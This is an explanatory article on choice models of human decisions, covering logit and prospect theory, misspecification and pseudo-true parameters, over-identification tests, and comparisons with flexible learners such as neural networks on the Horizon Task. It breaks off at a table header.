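# Simple Parametric Models and Flexible Learners of Human Choice: Misspecification, Underfitting and How to Combine the Two

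## Choice models, flexible learners and the sources of prediction error

A choice model is a mathematical rule that takes a description of a person's options and predicts which one they will choose, usually by giving each option a probability. Transport planners use choice models to forecast how many commuters will ride a new train line, and psychologists use them to study how people weigh risks. Choice models come from two traditions. Structural behavioural models derive choices from assumed preferences, beliefs or mental processes, and have a few parameters that each have a behavioural meaning, such as aversion to risk. Flexible learners, such as neural networks and random forests, learn how choices depend on the situation, with few assumptions about the form of that relationship.

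Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes economic modelling and machine learning as searches through a set of candidate rules for the one with the smallest average error on the data. Economists start with a small set that has structure built in, so they can interpret the rule they find. Machine learning starts with a very large set, which can approximate complicated behaviour but yields rules that are hard to interpret. This is a drawback because researchers usually want an explanation as well as a forecast. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, point out that prospect theory gives formulas for which of two gambles people will take and also explains why, for instance that people overestimate the likelihood of rare events.

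### Random utility and the logit formula

Many structural models of choice among a handful of options rest on the idea of random utility. Option i is worth U_i = V_i + e_i to the person, who takes the option with the highest total. The analyst can compute V_i from measured attributes, such as the fare and travel time of a bus. The remainder e_i covers everything the analyst does not see, so the best the analyst can offer is a probability. If the remainders are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), that probability takes the logit form, where the sum runs over all options on the menu:

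P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j)

This version measures V in units of noise. Replacing each V with V/s makes the noise scale s explicit. If the bus is worth one unit more than the car and s = 1, the formula gives the bus a probability of 73%. Halving the noise raises that to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. As s shrinks towards zero, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 100%, and as s grows, it approaches 50%. Doubling s and every V together changes nothing, so we can infer only the ratio of value to noise from choices. Some researchers multiply V by a sensitivity parameter instead of dividing it by a noise scale, which is equivalent.

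The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) contrasts two interpretations of the randomness in choice models. Thurstone's and Luce's early psychological models treat individual choice as intrinsically probabilistic. McFadden, the economist who derived the logit from a theory of population choice, treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to information the analyst lacks. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, and researchers cannot distinguish between them using data with only one decision per person.

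A well-known weakness of the logit is that the ratio P(i)/P(k) depends only on V_i and V_k, whatever else is on the menu. If commuters split evenly between car and bus, and a second bus is added that differs only in colour, the logit predicts a third for each, when one would expect the car to keep about half. Nested logit models fix this by letting the unobserved parts of utility be correlated among similar options, and mixed logit models average over groups of people with different tastes. According to the Academy, McFadden and Train showed that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model to any degree of accuracy. Structural models can therefore be flexible, though each addition requires more data.

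The word "regularity" has two meanings in this field. Behavioural regularity means that predictions move in the expected direction, such as demand falling when cost rises. Under the regularity axiom, adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. The logit always satisfies the axiom, because a new option adds a positive term to the denominator and leaves the existing options' numerators unchanged. But its predicted demand falls with cost only if the estimated weight on cost is negative. Researchers can test any fitted model for either property.

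### Lotteries, expected utility and prospect theory

Much of the evidence on simple and flexible models comes from lotteries, that is, lists of money prizes with their probabilities. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount a person values the same as the lottery. Take a lottery that pays a larger prize H with probability p and a smaller prize L otherwise. Under expected utility theory, the person averages the utilities of the prizes, and the certainty equivalent is the sure amount with that same utility:

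CE = u⁻¹( p·u(H) + (1−p)·u(L) )

A common utility function is power utility, u(z) = z^α. The certainty equivalent equals the expected value when α = 1 and is lower when α is below 1, in which case the person is averse to risk.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, adds the idea that people do not take probabilities at face value. (It also treats losses differently from gains, which does not matter for lotteries with no losses.) For two outcomes the change is small: a decision weight w(p) takes the place of p in the formula above. A standard form is

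w(p) = δp^γ / ( δp^γ + (1−p)^γ )

In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) describe α as controlling the curvature of utility, γ as controlling the shape of the probability weighting, and δ as capturing optimism or pessimism by shifting weight towards the larger prize. Setting γ = δ = 1 gives expected utility.

This example applies each theory to a person facing a 10% chance of 100 dollars and otherwise nothing. With α = 0.8, the utility of 100 dollars is 100^0.8 = 39.8. Expected utility is then 0.1 × 39.8 = 3.98, which gives a certainty equivalent of 3.98^(1/0.8) = 5.62 dollars. Prospect theory with the same α, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1 gives w(0.1) = 0.25, a weighted utility of 9.95 and a certainty equivalent of 17.68 dollars. The same steps give the table's values for a 90% chance.

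| Chance of 100 dollars | Expected value | Expected utility (α = 0.8) | Prospect theory (α = 0.8, γ = 0.5, δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.00 | 5.62 | 17.68 |
| 90% | 90.00 | 87.66 | 69.80 |

The prospect-theory person overpays for a small chance of winning and gives up a lot to avoid a small chance of winning nothing. No single α in the expected utility formula reproduces both numbers. Matching the first requires α = 1.33, which is risk-seeking, and matching the second requires α = 0.29, which is very risk-averse.

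To predict a choice between two lotteries instead of a price for one, researchers put the weighted value of each lottery into the logit formula. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) does this with a parameter for how sensitive choices are to the difference in value.

### What makes a model structural

A structural parameter is supposed to describe the person, not the situation. If α measures someone's attitude to risk, the analyst can estimate it from one set of lotteries and use it for another, or for an insurance plan that no one has sold yet. Forecasts of new policies depend on being able to reuse estimates in this way. McFadden, for example, predicted demand for BART, the rapid transit system in the San Francisco Bay Area, when it was new.

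Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, give an example of parameters that don't carry over to new settings. In an experiment by El-Gamal and Grether, people saw six balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and guessed which cage it was. They knew in advance the probability that the experimenters had picked cage A, which was one third, one half or two thirds. One model has a cutoff for each of these probabilities, and people choose A if the number of balls of a certain type exceeds the cutoff. The model is easy to understand, but it has no cutoff for a starting probability of 0.4. Mu and colleagues replace the cutoffs with two weights, one on the evidence from the balls and one on the starting odds, which work for any starting probability. A person whose weights both equal one, and who has no built-in leaning towards either cage, follows Bayes' rule, the correct way to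 combine the evidence with the starting odds.

Whether such weights are stable is an empirical question. The lottery table shows how stability can fail. An analyst who fits expected utility to the prospect-theory person's choices gets an α that depends on which probabilities are in the data. As more data of the same kind accumulate, the estimate converges to a value that econometricians call the pseudo-true parameter.

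### Random forests and neural networks

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree splits the lotteries into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as "is the top prize above 50 dollars?", then splits those groups again, and predicts the average response within each final group. At each split, the algorithm picks the question that most reduces the error. A single tree is sensitive to the data used to grow it, so the algorithm grows many, each on a random resample of the observations and often with a random subset of the inputs available at each split. The forest's prediction is the average of the trees' predictions.

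A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the prediction error. A network with just one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs if that layer has enough units. Structural models and neural networks can overlap. Mu and colleagues note that their structural model of the bingo-cage task is itself a two-layer network. Unlike in an ordinary network, theory fixes its inputs and connections in advance, which leaves only a few numbers to learn.

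### Measuring prediction error

For numerical answers such as certainty equivalents, the usual measure is mean squared error, the average of (prediction − response)². The best single prediction under this measure is the mean response. Taking the square root expresses the error in units of money.

For choices, the usual measure is the log-likelihood, the sum over all observed choices of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option actually chosen. It is never positive, and higher is better. Confident mistakes cost a lot: an option with predicted probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 when someone chooses it, and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, turned this into an index that resembles the share of variance explained:

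pseudo-R² = 1 − L / L₀

L is the log-likelihood of the fitted model, and L₀ is that of a model with only a constant for each option, which in the simplest case predicts the overall shares. If 100 people split 60 to 40 between two options, L₀ = −67.3, and a model with L = −50 scores 0.26. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities can get a score that readers used to ordinary R² tend to find disappointing. If people choose A with probability 0.8 in half of all problems and 0.2 in the other half, such a model would score only about 0.28.

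A model's error on the data used to fit it understates its error on new data, especially when the model is flexible. Researchers therefore fit models on a training set and measure error on a held-out test set. In K-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into K parts, fit the model on all but one, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on each part once. They then average the K errors to estimate the model's error on new data. They choose settings such as the depth of a tree using a separate validation set, because tuning them on the test set would bias the error estimate. These methods measure performance on new data of the same kind. If every lottery in the test set also appears in the training set, researchers learn little about how well the model predicts choices involving unfamiliar lotteries.

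### Four sources of error

A model can miss for four reasons:

- its form is too narrow to contain the true pattern;
- its parameters are poorly estimated;
- relevant inputs went unmeasured;
- the choice itself is partly random.

For a fitted rule, write E(fitted) for its expected error on new data, E(best in class) for the error of the best rule the model allows, and E(ideal) for the error of the best possible rule using the same inputs. Then

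E(fitted) = E(ideal) + [E(best in class) − E(ideal)] + [E(fitted) − E(best in class)]

The first bracket is the error from a narrow functional form, and the second is the error from poor parameters. E(ideal) is the irreducible error, which comes from both unmeasured inputs and randomness. It is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. If one person always values a lottery at 20 dollars and another always values it at 40, a model given only the lottery will make errors that a model also given the person's identity can avoid.

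*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) compares three rules on 25 two-outcome lotteries from an experiment by Bruhin and colleagues. Predicting the expected value gives a cross-validated squared error of 98.32. Prospect theory with three parameters gives 63.75, and an unrestricted rule, a lookup table of the average response to each lottery, gives 61.87. The lookup table therefore makes about 97% of prospect theory's remaining error too, because different people price the same lottery differently. A narrow form and imperfect estimation together account for at most about two points of squared error, so a better formula could improve predictions for these lotteries very little. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) argue in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* that a large gap to the best achievable error is a reason to look for new patterns in the existing inputs, while a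 small gap is a reason to measure other inputs.

A model's parameter values can matter as much as its functional form. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) holds the form of prospect theory fixed and varies where its parameters come from. With parameters fitted to the data, the theory achieves 97% of the possible improvement over a naive guess, a share known as completeness. With parameters drawn from a distribution based on earlier studies, completeness is 64%. With parameters drawn uniformly from the whole permitted range, the theory does worse than guessing the midpoint between the two prizes.

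### Misspecification, underfitting and overfitting

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the true process. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues regard most models as at least slightly misspecified. A fitted model underfits when it misses patterns that could be predicted from the available inputs. Either problem can occur without the other, though people often confuse them.

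If the data on the prospect-theory person contain only lotteries with a 10% chance of a prize and otherwise nothing, expected utility with α = 1.33 predicts every certainty equivalent exactly, for prizes of any size. The model does not underfit these data, but it is wrong. It implies that the person is risk-loving, and it predicts a certainty equivalent of about 92 dollars for a 90% chance of 100 dollars, when the person would say 70. Testing the model on held-out data from the original lotteries could not have revealed this error.

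A rich model can fail in the opposite way, by not learning an answer it is able to represent. If a neural network's training stops too early, its weights stay near their arbitrary starting point. Heavy regularisation, a penalty on large weights, has a similar effect. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses kernel ridge regression, a flexible method whose penalty has a strength λ. If the data consist of m responses to a single lottery, the method predicts their average multiplied by m/(m + λ). With 100 responses, that is 99% of the average when λ = 1 but 10% when λ = 900, even though the method can represent the right answer.

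Limited effort can also cause underfitting. Fudenberg, Gao and You gave the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 the noise-free values of 100 simulated lotteries and asked it to write a program to predict the values of others. When the model used its lowest reasoning setting without running code, its programs had on average 0.33 times the squared error of the expected-value rule. At high effort, the ratio was 0.09. Three-parameter prospect theory, fitted to the same simulated data, had a ratio of 0.12.

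Overfitting is the opposite failure, in which the fitted model reproduces chance patterns in its training data that do not recur. Suppose each entry in the lookup table comes from a single response instead of the average of many. The table's training error is then zero, but its expected error on a new person's response roughly doubles, to about 123, because the variation among people now affects both the entry and the new response. The expected-value rule, which learns nothing from data, has a lower error of 98.

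Overfitting produces a gap between training and held-out error, and underfitting produces a higher held-out error than a better-fitted model achieves with the same inputs. Misspecification may not be detectable from training or held-out error until the model is tested on different lotteries.

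## What a misspecified choice model estimates

Researchers usually estimate choice models by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. If the model is correct, the estimates converge to the true values as data accumulate. If it is wrong, they usually still converge. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) shows that the limit is well defined, but that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". An estimate from a large dataset can therefore be very precise and still differ from the quantity the researcher wants to measure.

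### The limit of maximum likelihood

Suppose that problem x makes up a share q(x) of the choices in a dataset. Let g(y|x) be the true probability that people choose y in that problem, and let f(y|x, θ) be the probability under a model with parameters θ. As the data grow, the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the pseudo-true value, which is the θ that minimises

D(θ) = Σ_x q(x) Σ_y g(y|x) log[ g(y|x) / f(y|x, θ) ]

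D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the truth. It is the average log-likelihood the analyst loses per choice by using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If 80% of people choose A and the model gives A a probability of 60%, the loss is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4) = 0.092 per choice, or about 92 points over 1,000 choices. D is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise.

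*MLE under model misspecification* (Stanford lecture notes, 2016) gives a short derivation. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood per observation approaches its expected value under the true process. That expected value equals a constant independent of θ minus the divergence D(θ), so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the divergence.

In a review of White's later book on the subject, the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes this as convergence to the best approximation to the truth instead of to the truth itself. When the model is wrong, which approximation is best depends on the shares q(x), because a θ that improves the fit in one problem typically worsens it in another. The limit is then a compromise determined by the mix of problems, which the researcher chooses in an experiment. The mix does not affect the limit when the model is correct, because the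 true θ brings the divergence to zero in every problem.

More data do not help with this, because they only bring the estimate closer to the pseudo-true value. White also derived standard errors that remain valid when the model is wrong. These measure how far the estimate is likely to be from the pseudo-true value, but they do not account for the distance between that value and what the analyst wanted to know.

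### Risk attitudes that depend on the lotteries

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used a probability weighting function with a single parameter:

w(p) = p^γ / ( p^γ + (1−p)^γ )^(1/γ)

Their median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61, which gives w(0.05) = 0.132, w(0.5) = 0.421 and w(0.95) = 0.793. A person who weights probabilities this way and values money linearly has a certainty equivalent of z·w(p) for a gamble that pays z dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing.

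Now suppose an analyst assumes power utility with no probability weighting. Under that model the certainty equivalent is z·p^(1/α), so the α that fits a given lottery is log p / log w(p). For a 5% chance, α is −3.00 / −2.03 = 1.48, and the analyst concludes that the person seeks risk. For a 50% chance, α is 0.80, which implies mild risk aversion, and for a 95% chance it is 0.22, which implies extreme risk aversion. The size of the prize cancels out, so varying it would not reveal the problem.

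Real people show the same drift. Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between lotteries and a range of sure amounts, and reported the median certainty equivalent for each lottery. The table shows the results of the analyst's formula for the hypothetical person and for those medians.

| Chance of 100 dollars | Certainty equivalent, hypothetical person | Implied α | Median certainty equivalent, experiment | Implied α |
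|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.16 | 1.48 | 14 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 29.07 | 1.12 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 42.06 | 0.80 | 36 | 0.68 |
| 75% | 56.83 | 0.51 | 52 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 79.32 | 0.22 | 78 | 0.21 |

An analyst who used only 25% chances would have concluded that the median participant was exactly risk-neutral. The pattern also appears within individuals, so it is not just a result of medians combining cautious and bold people. All 25 participants were mostly risk-averse for gains with a probability of at least 50%, and 24 of them were mostly risk-seeking for gains with a probability of 10% or less.

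Even when a study uses several probabilities, the estimate depends on how often each one appears. Suppose the analyst fits one α to the hypothetical person's certainty equivalents for 5%, 50% and 95% chances of 100 dollars, treating errors as normally distributed with equal variance, so that maximum likelihood amounts to least squares. With equal numbers of each lottery, the estimate converges to 0.81. If the 5% lottery appears eight times as often as each of the others, the estimate converges to 1.30, and if the 95% lottery does, it converges to 0.38. Two teams using these last two designs could study the same person and publish opposite findings, one that the person is risk seeking and the other that the person is risk averse, both with tiny standard errors.

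The estimate also depends on the estimation method. If the analyst minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the certainty equivalent instead of in dollars, the balanced design gives 1.41 instead of 0.81, because the 5% lottery has far more influence on the fit on a log scale. If the model were correct, both methods would converge to the same α, and the only reason to prefer one would be precision. Bugni and Ura (2018), in *Inference in dynamic discrete choice problems under local misspecification*, note the same difficulty with models of people who plan ahead, where different estimators typically converge to different pseudo-true values, which may have no relation to the structural parameter.

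### A taste for cars that depends on the number of buses

The logit's trouble with similar options is usually illustrated by a bad forecast, in which adding a second colour of bus cuts the car's predicted share from a half to a third. The problem also affects the estimated parameters. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives a version in which cars and buses take the same time and travel time is the only attribute. The coefficient on travel time then cancels out, so no value of it can produce the expected shares of 50% for the car and 25% for each colour of bus.

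Most analysts would add a constant c for the car, to capture comfort, privacy and anything else that the attributes leave out. With n colours of bus, the car's predicted share is

P(car) = exp(c) / ( exp(c) + n )

Data from a city with two bus colours give c = log 2 = 0.69, which reproduces the shares exactly, while data from a city with the same commuters but only one colour give c = 0. The analyst would conclude that people in the first city have a stronger taste for cars. If the second colour disappeared, an analyst using the first city's estimate would forecast a car share of 67%, but the actual share would stay at 50%.

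Pooling equal amounts of data from the two cities gives exp(c) = √2, or c = 0.35. The fitted model then predicts a car share of 59% with one colour and 41% with two. The true share is 50% in both cities, so both predictions are wrong, but their average is exactly right, as it must be when the model has a free constant for the car.

According to course notes by Germán Rodríguez, Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 from the requirement that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called this property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model that, like the nested logit, allows for correlation between similar options. With two identical buses, that correlation is perfect and the car's share stays at one half.

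### Two consistent groups that look like noise

Suppose half of a population always chooses the safer of two lotteries and the other half always chooses the riskier one. An analyst who doesn't know about the two groups fits one logit to everyone. In this model, the probability of the safer choice is 1/(1 + exp(−b·d)), where d is the difference in risk between the lotteries. Half of the choices are safe whatever d is, so the estimate of b converges to zero. The log-likelihood is −0.69 per choice, the same as for coin flips, and the pseudo-R² is zero.

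An analyst who read b = 0 as indifference to risk or as unlimited decision noise would be wrong about every person. If the groups split 60 to 40 and d = 1 in every problem, b converges to log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. It would also be wrong to read this value as a slight preference for safety with a great deal of noise, because no one in either group chooses that way.

Whether anyone can discover the mistake depends on the data. If each person makes one choice, the model with b = 0 matches the data perfectly. If each person makes ten choices, the same model implies that only one person in 512 will choose the same way all ten times, when in fact everybody does. The remedy is to let tastes differ between people, as in the mixed logit. McFadden and Train, in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, also describe a simple test of whether a model already allows for enough variation in tastes. (Structure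 can hide as noise within one person's choices as well, and letting people differ does not fix that.)

### Statistical and econometric misspecification

In some of these examples the model fits badly, and in others it fits perfectly but is still wrong. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2026) name these two situations in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*. They treat a model as a set of permitted pairs (θ, P), where P is the distribution of the data and θ is the quantity of interest, such as the demand for a new train line. A model is statistically misspecified if no permitted pair contains the actual P, so no parameter value fits the data. It is econometrically misspecified if the true pair (θ, P) is not in the set. Some parameter value may then fit the data perfectly but still give the wrong θ.

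Statistical misspecification implies econometric misspecification, but not the reverse. The table sorts the examples by what the analyst observes.

| Data and model | Does some parameter value fit? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only 5% lotteries, power utility | Yes, α = 1.48 | Predicts about 97 dollars for a 95% chance of 100, when the true value is 79 |
| Lotteries at several probabilities, power utility | No | α depends on the mix of lotteries |
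| Two colours of bus, logit with a constant | Yes, c = 0.69 | Predicts a car share of 67% with one colour, when the true share is 50% |
| Both cities pooled, same logit | No | Wrong share in each city |
| Two opposed groups, one choice each | Yes, b = 0 | Treats consistent people as random |
| Two opposed groups, ten choices each | No | Far too few people choose the same way every time |

In every pair of rows, the people and the model are the same, but the second row has more varied data. This is the main practical argument for experiments that vary probabilities, menus and repetitions, even if the analyst only cares about one of them.

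Andrews, Chen and Tecchio add that the distinction makes sense only if θ has a true value outside the model, a condition that matters a lot for behavioural models. A certainty equivalent or a market share has such a value, but a preference parameter tied to a particular formula may not. If someone's behaviour does not come from power utility, that person has no true α. It is then better to ask whether the model gets some observable quantity right, such as the price the person would pay for a lottery outside the experiment.

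### What over-identification tests can reveal

A model is over-identified when the data provide more equations than the model has unknown parameters. The extra equations allow a test, because different parts of the data should all give the same parameter values if the model is correct.

Suppose an analyst fits expected utility to Tversky and Kahneman's median certainty equivalents and allows any utility function u that rises with money, not just a power function. Set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. A certainty equivalent of 36 dollars for a 50% chance of 100 then means u(36) = 0.5, and 25 dollars for a 25% chance means u(25) = 0.25. The five lotteries over 100 dollars give five equations for five unknown utilities, so the model fits perfectly and these data cannot test it.

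Another lottery in the experiment offered a 50% chance of 50 dollars, and its median certainty equivalent was 21. Under expected utility, u(21) must then be half of u(50). Since 50 is more than 36, u(50) is above 0.5, so u(21) is above 0.25. But u(25) is 0.25, so 21 dollars would have to be worth more than 25, which is impossible if utility increases with money. Still, the gap is only four dollars and the medians come from 25 people, so the analyst needs a way to compare such gaps with sampling error before rejecting expected utility.

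Hansen's J-statistic does this. When the measurements are independent, it is the sum of squared gaps between the data and the best-fitting model, with each gap divided by its standard error:

J = Σ_i ( gap_i / standard error_i )²

If the model is correct, J follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with as many degrees of freedom as there are surplus equations. The balanced design with 5%, 50% and 95% lotteries has three equations and one parameter, so there are two degrees of freedom and the 5% critical value is 5.99. The best α is 0.81, and the observed values differ from the model's predictions by about +10.7, −0.3 and −14.5 dollars. If each average has a standard error of 2 dollars, J is about 81 and the analyst rejects the model. If the standard errors are 10 dollars, J is about 3.3 and the analyst does not reject the model, although it is still wrong.

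So passing the test may only mean that the sample was small. Kline (2026), in *Repairing Locally Misspecified GMM*, distinguishes global from local misspecification. Under global misspecification, the errors in the equations stay the same size as the sample grows, so the test generally gains power. Under local misspecification, theorists study models that are wrong by about as much as the sampling noise by assuming that the errors shrink in proportion to it. The test's power then does not grow with the sample, although the bias remains comparable to the standard error.

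The test can detect a misspecified model only if no single value of α satisfies all the equations, so having more equations than parameters is not enough. An analyst who offers a 5% chance of winning 50, 100 or 200 dollars in three separate gambles also has three equations and one parameter. But α = 1.48 satisfies all three, so the test would reject the model no more often than it rejects a correct one, however much data the analyst collects.

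Economists seldom report the test. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio reviewed 36 papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2020 and 2024 that matched models to selected features of the data. Of the 22 with over-identified models, only three reported the J-statistic or its test, while 19 included some informal check of fit, often a plot. Kline suggests that rejections are awkward to explain to editors and referees. Kline also quotes the economist Thomas Sargent, who recalled Robert Lucas complaining in the early 1980s that such tests were "rejecting too many good models".

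This complaint has some merit, because if every model is false, a large enough sample will reject any model with testable implications, including useful ones. But Andrews, Chen and Tecchio show that J is worth reporting even for people who don't care about the test. If misspecification is local, a researcher who can choose how much weight each equation gets can, in large samples, find weights that produce a t-statistic of at least √J against any hypothesised value of the parameter. When √J exceeds 1.96, the researcher could therefore reject any value at the 5% level. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio could obtain the statistic for six papers. Three had at least one specification above that threshold, though the ordinary J-test rejected only one specification in one paper.

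### From the pseudo-true value back to the true one

A rejection does not tell the analyst how far the estimate is from the truth. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, explain why with some geometry. They assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the data perfectly, so sampling error plays no part, and that the model's equations are linear in the parameters. Let η be the list of errors in those equations at the true parameter value. It splits into two perpendicular parts. One part looks exactly like a change in the parameter, so the fit absorbs it. This part causes all of the bias and leaves J unchanged. No change in the parameter could produce the other part, which raises J and causes no bias. In suitably weighted units,

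‖η‖² = (undetectable part)² + J

Treating the pseudo-true value as the true value assumes that the model has no undetectable error, which would be a strange coincidence.

Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson find that a Bayesian who starts out believing that misspecification is almost certainly tiny, and that large errors are extraordinarily unlikely, will end up confident in the pseudo-true value. But if the Bayesian gives even a very small probability to a broader range of errors, and J is above zero, that confidence disappears. The data have shown that the errors are not tiny, so the broader belief determines what the Bayesian infers. They conclude that pseudo-true values are relevant for decisions only in special cases.

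They do offer something constructive. Suppose the analyst considers errors in all directions equally plausible, once the equations have been weighted appropriately. Then the size of the visible errors is informative about the size of the hidden ones. With k equations and m parameters, this interval covers the true value with the intended average probability:

pseudo-true value ± t · √( J / (k − m) ) · σ

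Here t is the critical value of a t-distribution with k − m degrees of freedom, and σ is larger when the equations respond only weakly to the parameter. The interval gets wider as the fit gets worse. A common alternative is to fix an upper limit on total misspecification. The range of possible values then shrinks as the fit gets worse, because a large J accounts for most of the permitted misspecification and leaves little room for bias.

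The lottery example becomes linear when we take logarithms, since log(CE/z) = (1/α)·log p. With the balanced design and equal weights, the pseudo-true value of 1/α is 0.71, and the formula gives a 95% interval of 0.28 to 1.14, or 0.88 to 3.6 for α. The interval contains the true exponent, which is 1 because the person values money linearly. But with only three lotteries and a wrong model, it is too wide to show whether this person's utility curves up or down, even without sampling error. The 95% coverage is also guaranteed only on average over the errors that the analyst considers plausible, and probability weighting is a systematic error in a particular direction.

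### When a wrong model is still useful

Very few models are correctly specified, so analysts should not discard a model just because it is wrong. Its pseudo-true value can still be a good summary if the analyst can say what it averages and if that average is close to what someone needs to know.

A misspecified model can still estimate an average of real effects, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Suppose a city sets bus fares at random, and ridership falls by 400 when the fare rises from 1 dollar to 2, and by another 200 when it rises from 2 to 3. A linear model is misspecified because the two effects differ. With equal numbers of days at each fare, its slope is −300 riders per dollar, the plain average of the two effects. If the fare is 1 dollar on 80% of days and the other days are split evenly between 2 and 3 dollars, the slope is −317. The design affects the estimate only by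 changing the weights in the average. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio cite Yitzhaki's general result that least squares recovers an average of the curve's slopes with weights that are never negative. With random assignment, this is an average of causal effects.

Similarly, the pooled estimates of α all lie between 0.22 and 1.48, the lowest and highest estimates from single lotteries. But this range runs from extreme risk aversion to clear risk-seeking, so knowing that the estimate is some kind of average doesn't tell us much. It is much more informative for a city official to learn that ridership falls by between 200 and 400 per dollar. The defence of a simple model is strongest when the true effect varies little over the range that matters, or when the model's users will face about the same mix of problems as in the data. An α of 1.48 is a good tool for pricing raffle tickets with a 5% chance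 of winning, but it would be a very poor guide to how much people will pay to remove a 5% risk of winning nothing.

Analysts can also choose the compromise deliberately. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio quote a study of health screening by Einav and colleagues, who gave more weight to data near age 40 because screening rates jump there and that jump contributes most to identifying their model. This weighting would be inefficient if the model were correct, but it makes sense if the model is only roughly right, because it prioritizes fit where it matters most.

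This defence faces two good objections. Critics such as Mogstad and Torgovitsky see a risk of reverse engineering, in which researchers start with a convenient estimator and then look for a question it answers. The reassuring result about weights also does not extend to every popular method. Some standard regressions for policies that start at different times in different places give certain effects negative weight, so the estimate can be negative even when the policy helped everywhere. Analysts therefore need to work out the weights for the method they are using before deciding what the estimate means.

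## Telling random choice from structure the model misses

Decision noise is the parameter most vulnerable to misspecification, because a model with few parameters can only treat behaviour it cannot express as noise. Suppose someone picks option A with probability 0.9 when rested and 0.1 when tired, and is rested half the time. If the data do not record tiredness, a model's best prediction is 0.5 for every choice. Its log-loss (minus the average log-likelihood per choice, so lower is better) is then 0.693, the same as if the person chose by flipping a coin. A model with tiredness as an input could reach 0.325.

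Missing structure can also inflate the estimated noise even when measured values still help predict choices. Suppose a person's choices between A and B follow a logit with a noise scale of 1, but an unrecorded factor adds 2 to the value of A half the time and subtracts 2 the other half. If A's measured value is 1 higher than B's, the person picks A 95% of the time when the factor adds 2 and 27% when it subtracts 2, or 61% overall. An analyst who omits the factor would need a noise scale of 2.2 to fit that 61%. So a group that looks noisier than another may just be more exposed to an unmeasured factor.

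### Flexible learners as a benchmark

Researchers can look for missing structure by comparing the simple model with flexible ones:

1. Fit the simple model and measure its log-loss on held-out choices, separately for each condition of the experiment.
2. Fit several flexible learners to the same inputs, with the same split into training and test data.
3. Add further inputs one at a time, such as the person's identity and history, to both kinds of model where possible.
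4. Check whether the conditions that looked noisier under the simple model still do.

If the flexible learners have a lower loss than the simple model in step 2, the simple model's form is too narrow. If the losses fall only in step 3, the inputs were too few. Using several learners guards against one that trains badly. A lower loss shows that the simple model misses some structure, but identifying that structure takes further work. An equal loss doesn't rule out missing structure, because the learners may have failed to find it too.

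### The Horizon Task

Some randomness in choice may be useful. A diner who always orders the best dish they have tried may never discover a better one, and experiments suggest that people choose more erratically when they have more time to benefit from a discovery. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to test whether this extra variability is really random.

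Luo and colleagues used data from the Horizon Task, in which people play short games with two slot machines. One machine pays 40 or 60 points on average, and the other's average is 4 to 30 points higher or lower. Single payouts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenters dictate the first four plays, and people then make either one free choice (the short horizon) or six (the long horizon). The main analysis uses only the first free choice, when people have the same kind of information in both conditions and the only difference is how many choices they have left. The data combine earlier studies and cover 1,392 participants and 169,376 games.

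The standard model for this task is a logit with three parameters:

P(a) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(ΔR + αΔI + B) / η ) )

ΔR is machine a's average payout so far minus the other machine's. ΔI is +1 if the participant has played machine a once and the other three times, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if they have played each twice. The information bonus α is therefore the number of points people would give up to try the less familiar machine. B is a bias towards one side of the screen, and η is the decision noise. Luo and colleagues fitted the model separately for each horizon and found, as earlier studies had, that α and η were higher when people had six choices left.

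They then trained seven kinds of network. On held-out games, the logistic model had a pseudo-R² of 0.217, while the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385. The best network had a log-loss of 0.426 per choice, compared with 0.543 for the logistic model. Even a network with only two units in its recurrent layer beat the logistic model.

These figures do not isolate the benefit of a richer form, because all the networks in this comparison received the participant's identity as an input. The accuracies are more informative because Luo and colleagues report them for each set of inputs. Accuracy here is the share of choices in which the model gave the chosen machine the higher probability. The networks' accuracies are averages over architectures.

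| Model and data | Short horizon | Long horizon | Gap (points) |
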